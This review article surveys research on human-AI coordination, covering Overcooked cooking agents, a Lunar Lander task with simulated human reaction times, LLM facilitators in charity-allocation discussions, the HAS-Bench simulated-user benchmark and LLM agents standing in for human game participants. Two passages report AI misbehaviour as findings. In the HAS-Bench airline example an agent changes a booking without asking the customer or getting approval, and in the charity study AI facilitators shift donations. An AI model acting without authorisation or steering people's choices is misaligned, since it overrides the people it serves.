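To test their argument, Carroll and colleagues built Overcooked-AI, a simplified version of the video game Overcooked. CoGrid's cooking game is modeled on Overcooked-AI. Each soup takes three onions and 20 time steps of cooking, and both cooks earn 20 points when one of them serves it. The game has five kitchens, including one so cramped that the cooks easily collide and another where neither cook can serve a soup without the other's help.

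Some of the agents learned by self-play, others by practising within a population of agents, and a third kind by playing with a program that imitates people. To build the imitator, the researchers recorded about 16 games between two people in each kitchen and used half of the recordings to train a program to do what people do in a given situation, a method called behaviour cloning. They used the other half to train a second imitator, the "proxy human", which they kept only for testing.

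The agents that had trained with themselves or one another did extremely well together and much worse with the proxy human. Part of the drop was unavoidable because the proxy is a weaker cook. To estimate how much, Carroll and colleagues trained another agent with the proxy, and its score shows roughly how well a team with the proxy can do. The self-play agents scored far below that agent when paired with the proxy, so the proxy's limited skill explains only part of their drop.

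Sixty people then each played in all five kitchens with one type of agent. The agent trained with the imitator scored higher than the other two types in three kitchens, and about as well as the better of them in the other two. Its overall advantage was statistically significant but smaller than with the proxy human.

Carroll and colleagues suggest that the advantage shrank because people adapt to their partners and the proxy can't. In the cramped kitchen, the self-play agent always carried soup along the same route, even when a person stood in the way, and people learned to stay clear. In a ring-shaped kitchen, it kept colliding with people until they gave way. Adaptation didn't solve every problem. In a kitchen with two pots, self-play agents used only the top one, and stood waiting for someone to deliver its soup while people filled the bottom one. These observations are informal, and Carroll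 and colleagues call their interpretation speculative.

They considered another explanation for the imitator's success. The imitator behaves more randomly than a trained agent, so an agent that practises with it encounters more situations. The benefit might come from that variety rather than from the imitator's resemblance to a person. They thought this unlikely but couldn't rule it out.

### Variety in place of human data

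Strouse, McKee and colleagues (2021), in *Collaborating with Humans without Human Data*, tested whether a variety of training partners is enough. Their method, Fictitious Co-Play, starts by training 32 agents separately through self-play. The agents differ only in their random starting point, but this leads them to different conventions. The researchers save each agent at the start of training, halfway and at the end, which gives 96 partners at three levels of skill. A new agent then learns to play with all of them. The partners no longer change, so the new agent has to do all the adapting.

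S(π, ρ) is the average score of agent π with partner ρ. Self-play searches for the π with the highest S(π, π), while Fictitious Co-Play searches for the π with the highest average S(π, ρ) over every ρ in the pool.

The new agent did much better when its training pool included less skilled partners. With a program that imitates people, the agent and its partner delivered an average of 10.6 dishes per game, but only 4.7 if the pool had contained just fully trained agents. With a partner that had learned nothing, the same change to the pool cut the average from 8.6 to 1.0. An agent that has practised only with experts apparently doesn't learn to compensate for a partner's mistakes.

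In the test with people, 114 participants each played 20 one-minute games with different agents. Teams with the Fictitious Co-Play agent scored highest on average, ahead of teams with an agent trained on human data. This supports the explanation that Carroll and colleagues had doubted. However, the imitator in this comparison had learned from half of just five recorded games per kitchen, and more data might have produced a better partner.

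Participants also reported which of their last two partners they preferred. They clearly preferred the agent trained on human data to agents that had trained in a population, even though they delivered about the same number of dishes with each, so scores alone would not have shown this preference.

All these agents trained in the same kitchen where they were tested. Zhang, Liang and colleagues varied the kitchens as well as the partners in *Unifying Partner and Environment Diversity to Improve Human-AI Coordination* (2026). They built on research by Jha and colleagues, who found that a self-play agent works better with unfamiliar people if it has practised in many kitchens. A convention such as "always use the top pot" is of little use when the pots are in different places from one kitchen to the next.

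However, varied surroundings don't remove conventions entirely. In Zhang and colleagues' second task, two agents get a reward only if they meet at either of two goals. With an unfamiliar partner and new goal positions, an agent that had practised in many settings but only with copies of itself scored about half as much as one that had also practised with varied partners. The self-play agents in Overcooked also had different habits. When holding an onion just below a pot, some tended to turn towards it and others to walk left.

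Zhang and colleagues therefore combined varied kitchens with a pool of partners at several skill levels. They also trained their agent to predict the next state of the kitchen, which it can do well only by learning to anticipate its partner's actions. Its cross-play scores fell when they removed the prediction task.

| Method | Partners in training | Kitchens in training | People in the study |
|---|---|---|---|
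| Self-play | Copies of itself | The test kitchen | 60 in 2019, 114 in 2021 |
| Practice with an imitator | A program that imitates people | The test kitchen | 60 in 2019, 114 in 2021 |
| Fictitious Co-Play | 32 agents at three skill levels | The test kitchen | 114 in 2021, 73 in 2026 |
| Cross-Environment Co-Play, the method of Zhang and colleagues | Agents at several skill levels | Many other kitchens | 73 in 2026 |

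In the 2026 study, 73 people played with six agents in two kitchens. The new agent had the highest average score, and participants rated it the most adaptable, even though it had never trained in either kitchen and four of the other five agents had. But people played only 200 time steps with each agent, and the task was always to deliver soup. The study therefore doesn't show how well the agent would work with someone who has played with it for hours or who has a different goal.

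### How people adjust to an agent

Longer sessions show whether a mixed team improves with practice. McDonald and Gonzalez, whose tools for online experiments include a copy of the cramped kitchen, had 23 people each play 20 games with the same self-play agent. Paired with a copy of itself, the agent delivered about 7.5 dishes per game. The mixed teams delivered substantially fewer, as in the 2019 experiment. Their scores didn't change noticeably over the 20 games, while 18 pairs of people improved steadily.

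People delivered a growing share of the dishes, while the team's total stayed about the same. McDonald and Gonzalez think people probably improved, but that this hardly affected the score because the agent can do most of the work alone. People may instead have given up trying to change the agent's habits and taken over the one job it left open. Pairing the agent with a partner that does nothing would show how much a person can add. McDonald and Gonzalez present the experiment as a demonstration of their tools, and they recruited the two groups separately, so the groups may have differed from the start.

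They ran a similar test with a competitive two-player volleyball game. Rallies between a person and an agent lasted longer than rallies between two people, because the agent reliably returned the ball. The agent's skill was useful without a shared plan, as Carroll and colleagues would expect in a competitive game.

A low score in a cooperative game can also reflect a person's inexperience. In *Shaping Zero-Shot Coordination via State Blocking* (2026), 40 people played Overcooked with agents that had practised with varied, imperfect partners. Human-agent teams generally scored lower than pairs of agents, which the paper attributes to differences in people's experience. The paper also reports collisions per delivery, a more direct sign of poor coordination. *Diverse Conventions for Human-AI Collaboration* (2023) added another check by having eight people also play with an expert human partner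 who had practised adapting to different styles. If a beginner does well with the expert but badly with the agent, inexperience can't fully explain the low score.

Researchers can also hide coordination failures when they exclude participants from their analysis. *Leveraging Dual Process Theory in Language Agent Framework* (2025), an experiment in which people played Overcooked with an LLM agent, excluded three of 71 participants for missing data or passive play. McDonald and Gonzalez removed six of the 29 people who cooked with an agent, but only two of 20 human pairs, for being inactive or leaving the page. Some of these people were probably never paying attention. Others may have given up because their partner kept blocking them, in which case removing them would make the agent look better, as can also happen when people drop out of a group chat.

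### Partners with human reaction times

Timing can be an obstacle as well as conventions, because a plan that suits both partners can still fail if one carries it out more slowly than the other expects. Carroll and colleagues saw this with an agent that calculated a nearly perfect joint plan at every step. Much of its poor performance with the proxy human seemed to come from assuming its partner would move without delay.

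In *Cognitively Constrained Partners for Zero-Shot Coordination in Real-Time Partitioned Control*, Simmons, De Ath and Everson (2026) built human delays into the training partners. Their task is a version of the game Lunar Lander in which one player controls the main engine and the other controls the side thrusters. Neither player can land the craft alone or override the other.

The simulated partner controls the side thrusters under limits taken from research on human perception and movement:

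1. It sees the state of the game after an average delay of 80 to 110 milliseconds.
2. Once it has chosen an action, another 60 to 80 milliseconds pass before the thruster responds.
3. It then needs a recovery period of 120 to 150 milliseconds before it can choose again, and each press lasts at least 80 milliseconds.
4. It doesn't notice small changes in speed or tilt.

The delays vary from moment to moment. Each of the 45 training partners also has its own average delays and its own sensitivity to change, so the partners differ even though they all pursue the same goal.

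To see whether these limits produce human-like play, Simmons and colleagues compared the partners with 20 people who played alone.

| | People | Agents with limits | Agents without limits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Side-thruster presses per second | 0.94 | 1.62 | 6.12 |
| Average length of a main-engine press | 562 ms | 353 ms | 98 ms |
| Time with no engine firing | 45% | 31% | 45% |
| Time taken to correct a tilt | 286 ms | 131 ms | 146 ms |

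They summarised 22 such features with the energy distance, which is

E = 2 E|X − Y| − E|X − X′| − E|Y − Y′|

where X and X′ are two random players from one group, Y and Y′ are two from the other, and E before a vertical bar means the average. The formula takes the typical difference between the groups and subtracts the differences within each. The agents with limits were 4.12 from the people and the agents without limits 7.41, while two random halves of the human group were about 1.19 apart. The limits therefore made the agents more human-like overall, but still easy to tell from people. The last row of the table is the most awkward for the method, because the agents with built-in delays corrected a tilt even faster than those without, and in less than half the time people took.

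Simmons and colleagues then trained main-engine agents with four kinds of partner and tested each agent with new partners of all four kinds. No people took part in this test.

| Partners in training | Score with new partners of the same kind | Score with the other three kinds |
|---|---|---|
| With human limits | 203.4 | 266.6 |
| From a population trained together | 277.9 | 242.9 |
| From Fictitious Co-Play | 280.1 | 232.6 |
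| One partner that learned alongside the agent | 242.7 | 222.7 |

Only the agent from the first row scored higher with unfamiliar kinds of partner than with the kind it trained with. It had trained with slow, imprecise partners, which have human limits, and every agent scored lowest with those, so its unfamiliar partners were easier. When Simmons and colleagues compared pairs of agents on partners unfamiliar to both, it did about as well as the agents from the second and third rows. It scored 20.8 points more than the Fictitious Co-Play agent with the slow, imprecise partners, but it had trained with that kind.

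No one knows yet whether the method helps people. Simmons and colleagues plan a study in which 100 people will play alone and with all four types of agent. The study should also show whether the ranking from cross-play matches the ranking from play with people. Researchers have often assumed that the two match but have rarely tested it.

### An AI facilitator in a group discussion

In a group discussion, an LLM agent can influence a decision without making any choices. *Real-Time Group Dynamics with LLM Facilitation* (Parisi, Thain and colleagues, 2026) reports two Google DeepMind studies with 879 people. Groups of three used the chat platform Deliberate Lab to help divide $7,200 among nine real charities.

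In each of three rounds, group members privately divided a budget among three of the charities, discussed the choice for five minutes, and then privately divided the budget again. The more closely a group's final answers matched, the more weight they had in the actual donation. Members therefore had a reason to agree even if they cared about different charities.

| Study | People | Conditions, one per round in random order |
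|---|---|---|
| 1 | 204 in 68 groups | Gemini 2.5 Flash, Claude 4.5 Haiku or GPT-5 mini as facilitator, with the same simple instructions |
| 2 | 675 in 225 groups | Gemini as a facilitator that summarises, Gemini as a facilitator that steps in when it detects a problem such as premature agreement, or no facilitator |

The main outcome was how much the members' agreement changed from their first private answer to their second. Parisi and colleagues measured agreement with Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 if all members give the same answer and about 0 if they agree no more than they would by chance. They converted alpha to a scale from 0 to 100.

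Facilitators didn't significantly increase agreement. The second study was large enough to detect fairly small effects, but the task left little room for improvement because the median score after discussion was already 91 in the first round. A facilitator might do more for a group whose members hold different information or have interests that really conflict.

Facilitators affected where the money went. In the second study, the Global Fund for Women received 5.5 percentage points less with the facilitator that stepped in, and 3.8 points less with the one that summarised, than in rounds without a facilitator. An equal split gives each charity 33%, so the larger shift is about a sixth of an equal share. Parisi and colleagues hadn't planned this analysis in advance and looked at many charities, but with p < 0.001, the number of comparisons alone is unlikely to explain the result. The result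 would be less certain if the test counted each person, rather than each group, as one observation. Parisi and colleagues also report that Gemini raised donations to an animal charity in the first study, but that evidence is weaker because the study had no rounds without a facilitator for comparison.

They conclude from the transcripts that facilitators often repeated an unusual split that one member had proposed, which made it more prominent. This is plausible in a task that rewards agreement, because a group that needs to settle on numbers may choose the ones it has just seen repeated. Researchers could test this explanation by having the facilitator summarise people's reasons but leave out their numbers.

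Participation didn't become more equal with a facilitator. The variance in how many messages each member sent was 2.2 without a facilitator, 2.4 with summaries and 2.1 with interventions. The three members together sent 15 messages per round without a facilitator and 14 with either kind. Yet people who preferred a facilitator most often said that it made the discussion more inclusive, a reason they gave 196 times across the two types. After each round, people also rated whether they had felt heard, and the average was 4.5 out of 5 without a facilitator and 4.4 with one.

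Parisi and colleagues report that participants significantly preferred facilitated discussion. Two of the three rounds in the second study had a facilitator, so people choosing at random would also have picked a facilitated round two-thirds of the time. The opposite view was also common, since people who preferred no facilitator mentioned their group's existing agreement 239 times in their comments. Parisi and colleagues also write in their summary that people trusted the process more with a facilitator, but they surveyed participants about related things such as satisfaction and group effectiveness, and those ratings were no higher with a facilitator.

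### Coalitions of people and agents

In these discussions, the agent had no stake in the result. *Building coalitions involving agents and humans* (2007) describes earlier experiments in which people and software agents played a game together and could form teams. The game was based on the El Farol bar problem, in which everyone decides at the same time whether to go to a bar or stay at home, and staying at home is better if more than 60% go.

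With ten players, going is better than staying at home as long as no more than six go. Ten copies of an agent that follows one fixed rule would either all go or all stay at home, and both outcomes are bad. Behaving identically therefore leads to poor results in this game, although it helps in self-play in the corridor. Players need to make different choices, for example by taking turns, and the experimenters let them talk before deciding.

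The experimenters ran six sessions of up to two hours. The first two involved only people and introduced teams, which improved scores although the rules didn't force members to cooperate. The experimenters then wrote agents that reproduced strategies they had seen people use, and these agents played in the other four sessions. Coalitions formed among people, among agents, and between the two.

This shows that mixed coalitions are possible, at least when the agents use strategies that come from the same group of people. Testing whether copying those strategies was necessary would have required some sessions with agents whose strategies came from elsewhere.

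### Attention, reliance and responsibility

A team can also fail because its members have too much to keep track of, trust an agent too much, or don't know who is responsible for a task. These problems should matter more in teams with several AI agents. This section does not cover experiments with such teams, including the search-and-rescue studies that the US defence research agency DARPA has run in Minecraft. The studies above provide only indirect evidence.

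The charity studies give some reason to worry that reading an AI's messages distracts people from what others in the group are saying. In the first study, Gemini wrote an average of 539 words in each five-minute discussion, while the three people together wrote 116. In the second, the most common complaint about the summarising facilitator was that it interrupted too much. Neither finding shows that people missed something important because they were busy reading. A researcher could test this by giving groups long and short versions of the same summary, then asking people what the other members had proposed.

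Simmons and colleagues cite earlier research in which people took back large parts of a task they were supposed to share with an agent. People may do this because predicting the agent takes too much effort or because they don't trust it. These causes need different remedies, since a more predictable agent would reduce the effort but a more reliable one might not. Dividing the controls, as in Lunar Lander, stops people from taking over but doesn't remove either cause.

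Over-reliance means accepting what an agent does or says when one's own judgement would have been better. Researchers can detect it only if they know when the agent is wrong. The charity task has no correct answer, so the shift in donations shows influence but not over-reliance. In Overcooked, people don't receive advice that they could wrongly accept. A suitable test would include errors at known points and compare how often people catch them with and without the agent's suggestion.

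Unclear responsibility can cause failures even if everyone is attentive and trusts the agent to the right degree. In Overcooked, two cooks may both leave a finished soup in the pot because each expects the other to serve it. Both players receive the same reward, so the score doesn't show whose omission caused the loss. McDonald and Gonzalez counted each player's deliveries, but those counts can't distinguish an agreed division of work from a misunderstanding. To separate the two, an experiment could assign a task to one player in some games and leave it unassigned in others, then count how often nobody does it.

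## When simulated people stand in for real ones

Parisi and colleagues needed 879 people to compare a few ways of facilitating a five-minute discussion. Recruiting and paying so many people is slow and expensive, and a group that has already discussed a question can't come to it fresh again. Researchers therefore often use simulated participants, which are LLM agents instructed to act as a particular person or kind of person. A researcher can test ten different assistants with the same simulated customer, and no real customer is affected if an assistant cancels a flight by mistake.

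Using simulated people can save human participants a lot of time. *HAS-BENCH* (Wu, Huang and colleagues, 2026) tested five language models on 397 tasks that involve people, with LLM agents playing all the human roles. Human participants would have had to sit through at least 1,985 sessions, one for each task and model.

### How a simulated participant works

HAS-Bench describes each simulated person in separate fields, which software turns into instructions for a language model. The examples here describe an imaginary airline customer.

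| Part | What it specifies | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Persona | How the person tends to behave | An anxious first-time flyer, patient and passive |
| Goal | What the person wants and would accept | The cheapest economy flights on the following day |
| Private information | What the person knows and the agent does not | That she wants economy |
| Gaps in knowledge | What the person cannot tell the agent | Her booking's price category |
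| Rule for speaking | When the person says something | Only when the agent asks |
| Permissions | What the person may do | Approve or refuse a change, but not edit the booking |

When the agent asks a question, the model playing the customer receives it along with these instructions and writes a reply. Different traits affect different replies. For example, patience and cooperativeness mainly affect how the customer answers questions, while risk tolerance affects whether she approves an action.

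The private information largely determines what a task tests. If the agent's own instructions already say that the customer wants economy, it has no reason to ask. If the simulated customer knows which database entry counts as the correct solution, she may reveal it, and the agent will look better than it is.

### People and agents in one graph

Wu and colleagues built on earlier tests with simulated users. As they describe it, τ²-Bench (Barres and colleagues, 2025) lets a customer and an agent both act on the same state. For example, a phone customer might change a setting the agent cannot reach. Collaborative Gym (Shao and colleagues, 2024) gives a person and an agent a shared workspace where they can act without taking turns. Both usually pair one person with one agent, and researchers have limited control over how much the person takes part.

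HAS-Bench represents people and agents as nodes in one graph. Each node has a role, permissions and a limited view of the environment, and each link defines a relationship, such as who supervises whom or who hands work to whom. One task can therefore involve several agents and several people with different levels of authority. People can influence the work through three channels.

| Channel | What it affects | Example |
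|---|---|---|
| Clarification | Information the agent needs | The agent asks which account the customer means |
| Feedback | A plan or draft that already exists | The customer says a draft is too informal |
| Control | Whether, how and by whom an action happens | The customer stops the agent from sending a message |

The agent calls a tool to use a channel. Software pauses the agent, sends its request to the right person and adds the reply to the agent's memory. Each channel has its own tool, so researchers can switch off one channel and leave the others on.

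There are five levels of human authority. Wu and colleagues tested three of them.

| Level | Who does what | Tested |
|---|---|---|
| A1, full automation | The agent works alone | Yes |
| A2, minimal input | The agent asks only at a few key points | No |
| A3, equal partnership | Person and agent work back and forth | Yes |
| A4, agent-assisted | The person leads and the agent helps | In two of six domains |
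| A5, human-driven | The person is in charge throughout | No |

The level names overstate the human involvement in the experiments. At the "equal partnership" level, the simulated person mostly waited for the agent to ask. At level A4, the person also sent one prewritten message at a fixed point, and the agent had instructions to prioritize such messages and to seek approval more readily.

The tasks cover retail, telecom and airline customer service, coding, research proposals and bargaining. Most of the source tasks came from the benchmarks τ²-Bench and MultiAgentBench. Wu and colleagues reduced 2,749 tasks to 301 and adapted them so that a person had something to contribute, such as a fact, an unstated requirement or the authority to approve a risky action.

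### One airline booking at three levels

In the paper's main example, a customer wants to move a booking to the cheapest flights on the following day. Her existing booking is in business class, and she doesn't say at first that she wants economy.

- **Full automation:** The agent looks up the booking, asks nothing and rebooks her in business class without approval. It fails the task.
- **Equal partnership:** The agent asks which cabin and flights she wants. She chooses economy and names two flights. The agent confirms the choice, gets her authorisation and changes the booking correctly.
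- **Agent-assisted:** The agent also asks about the airport, the price and the dates, and wants permission to read the booking as well as to change it. The result is the same, but the conversation takes 50% more turns.

The first agent couldn't have known which cabin the customer wanted, so its failure reflects missing information more than a lack of skill. The example also isn't typical of the airline tasks. With GPT-4.1, the number solved without an error fell from five of 31 under full automation to three under equal partnership. But the average task score, which gives partial credit, rose from 46.4 to 56.9, so the agent got more details right.

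### How much the simulated partners helped

Of the five models, GPT-4.1 gained the most from equal partnership. The last column gives the share of tasks that failed under full automation but succeeded with a simulated partner.

| Domain | Tasks | Solved alone | Solved with a partner | Failures recovered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Airline | 31 | 16.1% | 9.7% | 7.7% |
| Bargaining | 27 | 7.4% | 33.3% | 28.0% |
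| Coding | 115 | 39.1% | 52.2% | 34.3% |
| Research | 30 | 13.3% | 66.7% | 65.4% |
| Retail | 94 | 34.0% | 42.6% | 25.8% |
| Telecom | 100 | 2.0% | 9.0% | 7.1% |

Wu and colleagues report in their introduction that equal partnership recovered up to 65.4% of failures and raised the task score by up to 36.7 points. Both figures come from GPT-4.1 on 30 research tasks, where 17 of its 26 failures became successes. Claude Sonnet 4 solved none of the same tasks, with or without a partner. Averaged over all five models and six domains, the share of tasks solved rose by 8.4 points and the task score by 11.5. Llama 3.1 8B, the weakest model, hardly benefited.

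The recovery rate can also be misleading because it ignores tasks that an agent solves alone but fails with a partner. DeepSeek-V3 solved six of the 30 research tasks alone and six with a partner. Its recovery rate was 25%, so six of its 24 failures became successes, and all six of its original successes must have become failures. Each task ran only once per setting, so some of these changes may be due to chance. Repeated runs under full automation would show how often a failed task succeeds on another attempt without help.

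The choice of tasks also favoured participation. The language models that reviewed the scenarios had to reject any that an agent with the same information, tools and permissions could complete just as well without a person. This makes sense for a test of cooperation, but the results can't show how often an agent benefits from a human partner in ordinary work.

### When more involvement stops helping

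Wu and colleagues compared A4 with the other two levels only for GPT-4.1 in coding and research, where an agent can reasonably start work without asking anyone.

| | Full automation | Equal partnership | Agent-assisted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coding tasks solved | 39.1% | 52.2% | 63.5% |
| Research tasks solved | 13.3% | 66.7% | 70.0% |

The paper concludes that giving humans more authority brings diminishing and sometimes negative returns. In research, the first increase in authority added 53 points and the second added only 3. In coding, the gains were 13 and then 11 points, so returns barely diminished. Neither average fell, but some individual tasks had worse results. Moving from equal partnership to A4 turned 27 failures into successes and 13 successes into failures.

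A language model reviewed those 13 cases and attributed seven to messages that came too early and six to redundant or distracting ones. The simulated person's message came at a fixed turn, whatever the agent was doing. A real person might have checked the agent's progress first and avoided some of these problems. The experiment is therefore better evidence about badly timed messages than about giving people more authority.

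When tested one at a time, the channels helped to different degrees depending on the task. When a task had an unstated requirement, clarification alone recovered 29% of failures and feedback alone 17%. When several people's wishes had to fit together, feedback alone recovered 35% and clarification alone 18%. In five of six types of task, the best single channel did better than all three together, though some of these gaps are small and based on few tasks.

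Control had the clearest effect. In tasks with actions that need human approval, 100% of runs were safe with control alone, compared with 51% for clarification and 54% for feedback. This follows almost directly from HAS-Bench's definition of safety, which counts a protected action as safe only if the log contains an earlier approval through the control channel. Without that channel, an agent can't obtain a valid approval, so a run is safe only if the agent doesn't take the protected action.

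### No result was checked with real users

Four human reviewers scored 79 HAS-Bench scenarios, with three reviewers for each, and judged 91% of them good enough. They assessed criteria such as whether the situation was realistic and whether the scoring criteria made sense. They didn't work with the agents or compare the simulated people's replies with those of real people.

In the main results for GPT-4.1, the model played both the agent and the person, and it also judged the answers that software couldn't score. The paper includes a plan for people to check 600 of these judgments but reports no results from that check. To test whether the choice of simulator mattered, Wu and colleagues had other models play the people in 60 tasks and kept GPT-4.1 as the agent.

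| Model playing the people | Tasks solved by GPT-4.1 |
|---|---|
| None (full automation) | 15.0% |
| GPT-4.1 | 26.7% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 30.0% |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 33.3% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 40.0% |

Every simulated partner helped, so the benefit doesn't depend on GPT-4.1 talking to itself, but the benefit ranged from 11.7 to 25 points. Wu and colleagues call their main results conservative because GPT-4.1 was the least helpful simulator. The results are conservative relative to those with the other language models, but real users could be less helpful than any of the models.

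Personas made an even larger difference in some domains. GPT-4.1's success rate varied by 63 points in bargaining, depending on whether the simulated person was cooperative, aggressive or yielding, but by less than 7 in the three customer-service domains. Anyone using such a test to predict how an agent will do in real negotiations therefore needs to know how many of its future partners resemble each persona. All five models date from 2024 and 2025. Newer ones may make better use of a partner, but their results would probably still depend on who the partner is.

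A useful check would be to have real people play the human role in a random sample of the tasks, with the same private information and permissions as the simulated people. Sixty sessions, rather than 1,985, would be enough to show whether real people answer as clearly and patiently as the simulated ones.

### Rehearsing before contacting anyone

A simulation can be useful even if it doesn't predict what people will do. For example, it can show someone how an assistant behaves before they let it write to real people. *DoubleAgents* (Long, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) presents a system for this. Its coordination agent organises a task by email, and other LLM agents can stand in for the recipients. A dashboard shows the state of the task, and the user can read and change the rules the coordination agent follows.

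In one example, a PhD student called Lee has to find dates for four seminar speakers. He describes one as a famous professor who often ignores emails and another as a friend who usually answers. He also uploads some old emails so the agent can copy his style.

1. The agent finds a rule that says to ask all speakers for their availability first. It shows Lee the rule, proposes a plan and drafts the emails.
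2. Lee corrects the date format in one draft. The next draft uses the corrected format.
3. A day of simulated time passes in one or two minutes. Three speakers reply, and one of them, Professor Tran, asks to speak by Zoom.
4. No rule covers this, so the agent asks Lee. He allows it, and the system saves his answer as a new rule.
5. The famous professor has still not replied after two working days. The agent drafts a short reminder, which Lee approves.
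6. The professor then offers a date that others also want, while another date remains empty, so the agent has to resolve a conflict.

Lee's simulated professor ignores the first email because Lee told him to, so the rehearsal shows what the agent will do if the real professor doesn't reply, but not how likely that is. For this purpose, a simulated person needs to create plausible situations, and how often they would occur matters less. The Zoom request was useful because it exposed a missing rule before a real speaker could receive a bad answer.

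The rehearsal still tests only the cases that come up. If simulated speakers never take offence or misread a date, Lee may overestimate how good his rules are. Long and colleagues had ten people use the system with simulated respondents over two days. The participants became more comfortable delegating and relied on the system more, but they still wanted control over unexpected cases and decisions that depended on context. Growing comfort is a good result only if the system is reliable, so a study of rehearsal should also count the mistakes that users later make with real recipients. Long and colleagues also tried the system in three real deployments, which is the right next step, but three are too few to show how often rehearsal prevents a mistake.

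### Similar groups, different individuals

Researchers who want to draw conclusions about people need stronger evidence that the substitution works. *Collective cooperation without individual fidelity in LLM agents* (Ferraz de Arruda, Gracia Lázaro et al., 2026) compared LLM agents with people from an earlier Prisoner's Dilemma experiment. Players were connected in a network, and in each round they made a single choice to cooperate or defect that applied to all their neighbours. Two neighbours who both cooperated earned 7 points each. If only one defected, the defector earned 10 points and the cooperator got nothing. If both defected, neither got anything. The agents saw the choices as "green" and "brown", to disguise the game.

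The team first tried nine models on a regular grid of 625 players with four neighbours each. The models' levels of cooperation differed widely. A version of Llama 4 came closest to the human average, so the team used it for the rest of the study. Some of the agreement between its groups and the human ones is therefore due to the team choosing the model that best matched people.

The experiment also included an uneven network, in which players had two to 16 neighbours, and versions in which neighbours changed every round. The table gives the share of rounds in which players cooperated. The spread is the standard deviation between individuals, in percentage points.

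| Network | People: average | People: spread | Agents: average | Agents: spread |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grid, fixed neighbours | 36.8% | 17.0 | 29.1% | 6.9 |
| Uneven, fixed neighbours | 40.5% | 15.8 | 31.4% | 14.8 |
| Grid, changing neighbours | 29.2% | 20.9 | 23.8% | 4.7 |
| Uneven, changing neighbours | 32.2% | 20.9 | 36.1% | 8.9 |

Cooperation among the agents fell early and then levelled off, as it had among people. With fixed neighbours, the type of network made little difference to cooperation in either group. But in three of the four cases the agents varied far less than the people did, and the averages differed by 4 to 9 points. The narrow spread also appeared with a second model, and giving agents different degrees of randomness didn't remove it.

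An average can hide such differences. Suppose that in one group of 100 players, 40 always cooperate and 60 never do, while in another group of 100, every player cooperates at random 40% of the time. Both groups average 40% cooperation. Now suppose a new rule removes anyone who defects in both of the first two rounds.

| | Mixed types | Identical players |
|---|---|---|
| Cooperation before the rule | 40% | 40% |
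| Players removed | 60 | About 36 |
| Cooperation among those who remain | 100% | 40% |

A researcher who tested the rule on identical simulated players would conclude that it does nothing, although it would completely change the mixed group. Removing players also affects the two groups differently. If 20 of the constant cooperators leave the mixed group, cooperation falls to 25%, but if any 20 of the identical players leave their group, it stays at about 40%.

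Players can also reach the same average while responding to one another in opposite ways. Let x be the share of a player's neighbours who cooperated in the last round, and let p be the probability that the player cooperates next. In another invented example, the two groups follow these rules:

people: p = 0.2 + 0.5x

agents: p = 0.6 − 0.5x

Both groups can settle at 40% cooperation, because both formulas give a 40% chance of cooperating when 40% of a player's neighbours cooperate. If an organiser then adds reliable cooperators so that 80% of a player's neighbours cooperate, a person has a 60% chance of cooperating and an agent has a 20% chance. The simulation would therefore predict that adding cooperators lowers cooperation, when it would raise it among real people.

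On the grid, real agents that had just defected responded to their neighbours' cooperation in the opposite way from people. For agents that had just cooperated, the probability of cooperating again differed from the human figure by an average of 39 percentage points. Replacing 20% of the agents with random players reduced this difference to 25 points, so the agents' lack of human irregularity explains only part of it.

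Ferraz de Arruda and colleagues conclude that agreement at the group level may be enough to forecast a group result under conditions close to those of the original experiment. It isn't enough to predict the effect of a new incentive or rule, which is what many simulations are for. A planner simulating a stadium crowd, for example, probably wants to know what happens when an exit closes or more children attend.

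This comparison covers one game, and newer models might match people better. But for any model, matching an average is weak evidence of matching individuals, because many different combinations of individual behavior can produce the same average.

### Players who do not adapt

Agents that match human behaviour in the first round of a game won't stay close to it later if they don't revise their expectations as people do. Teo (2026), in *LLM Agents as Static Level-k Players in Behavioural Games*, looks for this in two games. In the first, the beauty contest, everyone picks a number from 0 to 100, and the number closest to two-thirds of the average wins.

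Level-k theory describes how far ahead players think. A level-0 player picks without any strategy, so such players average about 50. A level-1 player expects this and picks two-thirds of 50, or about 33. A level-2 player expects opponents to pick 33 and therefore chooses 22. In general, a level-k player picks

50 × (2/3)ᵏ

which gets closer to 0 as k increases. People's first guesses cluster near 37, which suggests that many think about one step ahead. Human groups also contain a mixture of levels. Teo cites an earlier study in which leading models guessed about 18, between levels 2 and 3, so a more capable model may be a worse substitute for a person.

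The second is a ten-round public goods game with four players, where each contributed token returns 0.4 to every player. People typically contribute about half their tokens at first and less as the game goes on. The agents' contributions stayed level or rose at every model size.

Teo tested Qwen 2.5, a family of open models from 2024, with 360 combinations of settings, including six model sizes and five temperatures. Temperature controls how random a model's choices are. Raising it made the agents' choices more varied, but Teo found that it didn't reproduce the mix of strategies that makes people's choices vary. Choices can look equally varied on a graph whether they come from people who differ in how far ahead they think or from identical agents choosing randomly.

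Agents also cooperated more when the game had no fixed end. But when Teo told them which round was the last, they didn't start to defect, even though there was no future cooperation left to protect. Teo concludes that a model recognises the kind of game and applies a fixed level of reasoning it associates with that kind, without working out what the particular round requires.

That explanation fits the results, but the flat contributions alone don't establish it. An agent whose partners keep contributing the same amount has little reason to change its expectations, and here the partners were copies of the same model. A more direct test would pair an agent with partners programmed to lower their contributions steadily and see whether the agent lowers its own.

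The findings may also be specific to these models. Teo's paper is a working draft on one model family, and it cites a 2026 benchmark by Affonso in which models defected in the last round of games with a known end. The Llama 4 agents in the network experiment also reduced their cooperation in the early rounds. Teo's paper is therefore a good reason to check how simulated participants change over time, but it is weak evidence that all of them stay the same.

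### Trying out a study before recruiting people

Simulated participants have a more modest use, testing an experiment's setup, that doesn't require them to closely resemble people. Before an experiment starts, a researcher has to know whether the instructions are complete, whether each participant gets the right version and whether the software calculates payments correctly. *Executable Human Study Programs with Silicon Participants* (Liu, Shang and colleagues, 2026) presents a tool called HumanStudyProgram that turns a published study into a program for testing these things.

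The program communicates with participants through two commands. "Show" presents information, and "Ask" poses a question and collects the answer. Ordinary code does everything else. For the beauty contest, the program would do the following:

1. Show everyone the rules.
2. Ask each participant for a number from 0 to 100.
3. Calculate two-thirds of the average and find the closest guess.
4. Show the result and, if the study has more rounds, start again.

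The researcher can change the simulated participants and keep the procedure the same, or the reverse. Questions and answers normally become part of a simulated participant's memory. The researcher can exclude a question from that memory so that it doesn't affect later answers, which would be impossible with a real person.

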